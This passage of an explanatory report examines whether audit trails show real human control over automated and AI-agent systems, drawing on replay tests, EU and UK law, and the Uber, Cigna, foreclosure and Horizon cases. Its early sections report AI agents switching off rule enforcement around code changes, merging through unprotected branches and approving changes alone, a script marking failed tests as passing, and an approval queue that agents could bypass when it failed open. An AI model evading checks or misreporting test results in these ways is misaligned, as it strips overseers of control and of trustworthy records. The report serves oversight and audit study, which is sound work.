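Replaying the model itself is less reliable. When identical questions were rerun on a setting meant to minimise randomness, one model's answers changed between right and wrong on 8% of them. A different result therefore does not prove that somebody altered the log. Jarmak recommends storing everything that might change between runs, including model outputs, clock readings and answers from outside services, and feeding it back in during the replay.

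Even then, the recording may not contain enough. *NovaFabric* (2026) tested replay on ten recorded agent runs without contacting the live model. Only two completed their full workload within five minutes. The system had recorded every model call and tool call, but the records scored an average of only 0.652 out of 1 for completeness. The shop would have to pay for the replay software and for storing photographs, rules and model versions. It would still learn little about whether its refunds were right, because a replay can accurately reproduce a wrong refund.

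A similar test that takes less work than replay is to use the original records to recalculate whether a rule held, without trusting the software that enforced it. Manji did this for each code change by checking whether another account had approved the exact final version before it was merged and whether the required automatic test had passed on that version. For 786 changes, this took roughly a thousand requests to GitHub, few enough to repeat on a schedule.

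Between 28 September and 16 October, 24 changes failed the check. Agents had switched off enforcement around individual changes, a script had recorded failed tests as passing, and one agent had combined a series of changes through branches that the rule did not protect. The last case was outside the company's formal rule, but an auditor would still want to know about it. The same check passed all 263 changes to the main code from 3 October onwards, including 71 that only an agent had approved, because it can show that an approval came before a change but not that a person gave it.

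### Changing a human decision

Of the five conditions for a trail that shows human control, causal effect is the easiest to test directly. The shop can run the same case with opposite answers in a copy of its refund system connected to a dummy bank. Changing the amount to €10 also tests whether edits get through. If a model does some of the work after the decision, the shop should also repeat the run with the decision unchanged to see how much the output varies by itself.

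The main drawback is the work of building a realistic copy and repeating the test whenever the software changes. A test on ordinary claims can also miss a fault that appears only when something breaks. Jarmak therefore recommends disabling each component that the approval depends on, one at a time, and trying expired approvals, timeouts and other routes to the same action. These tests have to run in an isolated copy, because a system that fails one might otherwise carry out the action it was supposed to block.

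That advice reflects a failure in one of Jarmak's own systems. Jarmak had built an approval queue that let an agent prepare actions it was not allowed to decide on, but was supposed to wait for a person before carrying them out. An audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, which engineers call failing open. Commands could also run without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report that an approval existed even though the action had bypassed the person.

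Jarmak found a similar fault in another system, which was supposed to let an agent change code only after reproducing the bug. When a required program was missing, the system stopped enforcing the rule. Both accounts come from one engineer describing their own software, so they do not show how common such faults are. But both faults depended on a missing component, so a test with every component working could have missed them. A test for this kind of fault in the refund shop would be to switch off the approval service in the copy, submit a claim and see whether the dummy bank receives a payment.

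## What courts, regulators and investigators found behind records of human review

People outside an organisation can rarely test its approval service by switching it off. A driver who has lost an account, or a judge hearing the driver's case, has only the company's description of its review and whatever records it hands over. In several well-documented disputes, courts, regulators or investigators eventually found out what had actually happened, usually after years.

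### What European and UK law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
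| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to decide how to organise human oversight. Article 12 does not require the log to show what the overseer looked at, and it requires the identity of the people who checked a result only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A European standard on logging and oversight might fill this gap, but it was still in development when Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* in December 2025. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*,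 an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

No court has tested these duties because they do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

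Courts have so far relied on older law, mainly Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, for instance, when the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to reconsider.

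The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Under European guidelines from 2018, that person's involvement must be more than symbolic, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law. The Dutch data protection authority went slightly further in a draft of March 2025, which requires reviewers to use their authority to overrule the system when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

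The safeguards in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 apply when a decision lacked "meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the Act because this phrase is vague and a company might avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who does very little. It recommends logging whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction and why, but the research on written reasons suggests that an auditor would still have to check those reasons against other evidence.

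The GDPR and the AI Act also set different tests. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively. A clerk who clicks on every refund without looking has taken part in each decision, at least formally. A supervisor who watches the whole system and can stop payments may protect customers better than that clerk, even without taking part in most decisions.

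In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties would not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. They rely on a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. They also say it is "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. Uber's attempt to prove this took two rounds of litigation.

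### How the Uber drivers' case turned around

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told each driver that the decision was final. It told one, known in the judgment as driver 3, what behaviour had led to the decision, but gave the other three no details. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them.

Uber replied that the software only raised a suspicion, using dozens of rules. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. The two also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*. As described, this was a much better review than the refund shop's single click.

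In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made Uber's decisions about four drivers. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the human review. Two of the drivers won access to some of their data because Uber had not told them what it accused them of doing.

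Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying that the court had "confirmed that Uber's processes have meaningful human involvement". This overstated what the court had done, at least in the deactivation case, where the judge followed a rule about undisputed statements and did not examine what the risk team did. An audit that cited the judgment as evidence of careful review would be invalid, even if the reviews had been careful.

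On appeal, the drivers disputed that the review had been meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them, finding that the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4 were based solely on automated processing. The court said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

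Uber lost because it had not explained how the risk team's employees influenced the decisions, not because the court found that the team did not exist. There was also no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* mentions that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Such cases would have been evidence that the team sometimes learned information the software did not have, and perhaps that it sometimes disagreed with the software's output.

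Driver 3's case came out differently because Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation. The interview was undisputed, and the court considered it enough to make real human intervention plausible. This was a fairly low standard, since an interviewer can listen and then follow the software anyway. But the driver could also confirm that the interview took place, whereas only Uber could describe what its employees did at their desks. Uber's account of the desk review, like Janssen's bare log, was consistent with either a careful review or no review at all.

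Driver 3, however, lost. The court held that the right to an explanation of a decision's logic covers only fully automated decisions, and it refused one driver's request for information. Metikoš thinks this reading is too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch reading gives companies a strong incentive to produce records of human involvement, because a company that can prove a person was involved has less to explain.

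The appeal court had ordered Uber to explain the automated part of the decisions, including the factors and their weights. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the District Court found Uber had not done so for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU, the union behind the case, said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

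### A regulator finds no reviewer at all

In August 2026, after a separate investigation, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, for automatic deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings.

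Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also says few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Large fines of this kind are often reduced or overturned on appeal.

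The court and the regulator examined different steps. The court judged permanent deactivations for fraud, for which Uber described a review by two people. The regulator's findings on fraud concern the temporary block that came before any such review. A complete and accurate log of the final decisions could still omit the days or weeks when a driver had already lost income, a gap in coverage much like the one left by the fast lane in the refund shop. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a collective action that makes a similar claim about earlier steps, namely how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

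### Foreclosures, health claims and post office accounts

In many US states, a lender needs a court order to take a borrower's home. It usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge facts such as the size of the debt. In a case against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage signed the affidavit, which also carried a notary's stamp.

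Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending Bradbury as a volunteer, questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. Stephan admitted to signing such affidavits without personal knowledge of what they stated and without a notary present. In an earlier case in Florida, he had estimated signing about 10,000 documents a month, which would leave less than a minute for each in a 160-hour working month, even if he did nothing else. GMAC and other large lenders suspended many foreclosures that autumn, and in 2012 five of them agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

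The practice had gone on for years in courts where judges could have asked the same questions, and most homeowners had no lawyer to ask them. Yet US banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. A sworn statement could therefore be worthless as evidence even when its main claim was true. The regulators acknowledged that their review of the files might not reveal earlier errors, such as payments credited wrongly.

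Cigna, a US health insurer, used software to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim went to a company doctor, called a medical director, who could deny it along with many others at once. The record then showed each denial as a medical director's decision. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

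One patient in the story, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor who had questioned the denial of a blood test. But no patient could have calculated the 1.2 seconds from a single denial letter. The pattern came to light only because reporters obtained the company's figures and former employees described how the system worked. By then, Cigna had used the system for more than a decade.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple matching tool for common, low-cost procedures and did not use AI, and that nobody was denied care because patients had already received the treatment. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that doctors were not opening individual patients' files, which matters where the law or the policy promises a doctor's judgment. It doesn't establish how many denials were wrong, since comparing two codes may be enough to reach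 the right answer if a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one lawsuit proceed, without deciding whether the claims were true.

In the UK's Horizon scandal, the worst of these cases, the record failed to protect people and also helped convict them. From 1999, the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

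The accounts appeared to record the subpostmasters' own decisions. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters had to accept the figures to continue trading. The High Court found in March 2019 that the screen offered no way to dispute a shortfall. Subpostmasters could pay it at once or have it added to what they owed the Post Office centrally, and then had to ring a helpline to contest it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these were pseudo-options. A recorded acceptance was no evidence that the subpostmaster agreed the money was missing.

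A second judgment, in December 2019, found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of the system, some of these transactions could look as if the branch had entered them. The Post Office had long denied that Fujitsu could do this. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster, had complained about the system as early as 2000, and Computer Weekly had published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. A lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters finally established the facts, about twenty years after the system was introduced. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

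### Why oversight rules produce weak records

Dishonesty was only one cause of these failures. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Of the 19 that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 give people a right to have a human intervene afterwards.

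Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green says the policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use, and by letting the agency and the software's supplier blame the human when something goes wrong. The low catch rate in Anthropic's tester study fits the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to measure, because it depends on whether an agency would have rejected the system if it could not have promised human review.

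Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight, and *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the same remedy for the AI Act. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. It would also make seeded errors and similar tests a condition of using the system, rather than leaving them to a later auditor. But institutions can also approve documents without reading them, and a committee that meets once a month is not obviously better placed to review 200 pages of evidence than clerk-14.

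The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes meaningful human oversight, which improves a system's decisions, from oversight that is only a formality (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). One of its examples is a system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. If an adviser left somebody in the group that the software chose, the record could not show whether the adviser agreed with the choice or was just going along with it.

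In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many employees who were supposed to check the notices passed them on without proper review, partly because they had targets for how many to issue. Better screens or more training would not have removed the pressure to meet those targets.

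Even reviewers with enough time may have priorities other than fairness. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An audit trail could record well-informed, careful decisions by such people without being evidence that anyone was protecting applicants.

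The EDPS therefore suggests that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions itself. It does not offer this as an interpretation of the law. If the refund shop adopted this as a working rule, it would test refund-reader-3.2 as though no clerk would review its proposals, and treat the clerks' checks as extra protection.

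### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the failure protects the system and the organisation behind it.

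Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly with instruments that disagreed. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that years of automation had given them less practice at flying by hand and that the system handed over control at the worst possible moment, but does not claim that they made no mistakes.

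The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. The EDPS notes that the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone, and that US investigators also criticised Uber for not ensuring that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was plainly at fault to some degree, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that drove itself almost all the time, and people are known to be bad at that. The idea of a crumple zone is useful here for asking who else should share the blame with the driver.

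An audit trail of small decisions can make this problem worse. If the refund shop discovers 100 wrong refunds, its log will identify only the clerks, who had the least power over how the work was done. Horizon could even attribute transactions to subpostmasters who had not made them.

The shop could reduce the risk by recording managers' decisions in the same trail, in line with Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal. An entry could state, for example, who set the target of 30,000 clicks a month and what evidence that person had that clerks could review claims at that speed. This would take little work, because managers make few such decisions, but they would have to agree to create evidence against themselves.

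### What a poor record is still good for

The records in these cases were still useful. Uber's claim that two named roles reviewed each deactivation was specific enough for a court to ask what those people had done. Cox knew from Stephan's signature whom to question. Reporters could calculate the 1.2 seconds only because Cigna had recorded how quickly its doctors worked. In the Horizon litigation, Fujitsu's internal records of known errors helped the subpostmasters prove that the system had bugs. A company that keeps no records is harder to catch, so courts and regulators have good reason to demand them even if most of the entries are poor evidence of review.

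Most of the useful evidence came from sources other than the approvals themselves, such as how long the doctors took, what a witness admitted under oath or which faults the engineers had logged. An organisation that stores only "approved" and deletes the timings and error reports would keep the evidence that supports it and lose most of what could contradict it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would also have been of little use to people whose disputes lasted for years.

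The outcome also depended on what each side had to prove. In 2023 the Amsterdam court expected Uber to explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. Uber could not, and the court held the sparse record against the company. Courts in England and Wales had presumed since around 2000 that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence because they had no access to Fujitsu's error records, and some were sent to prison partly on the basis of equally sparse records.
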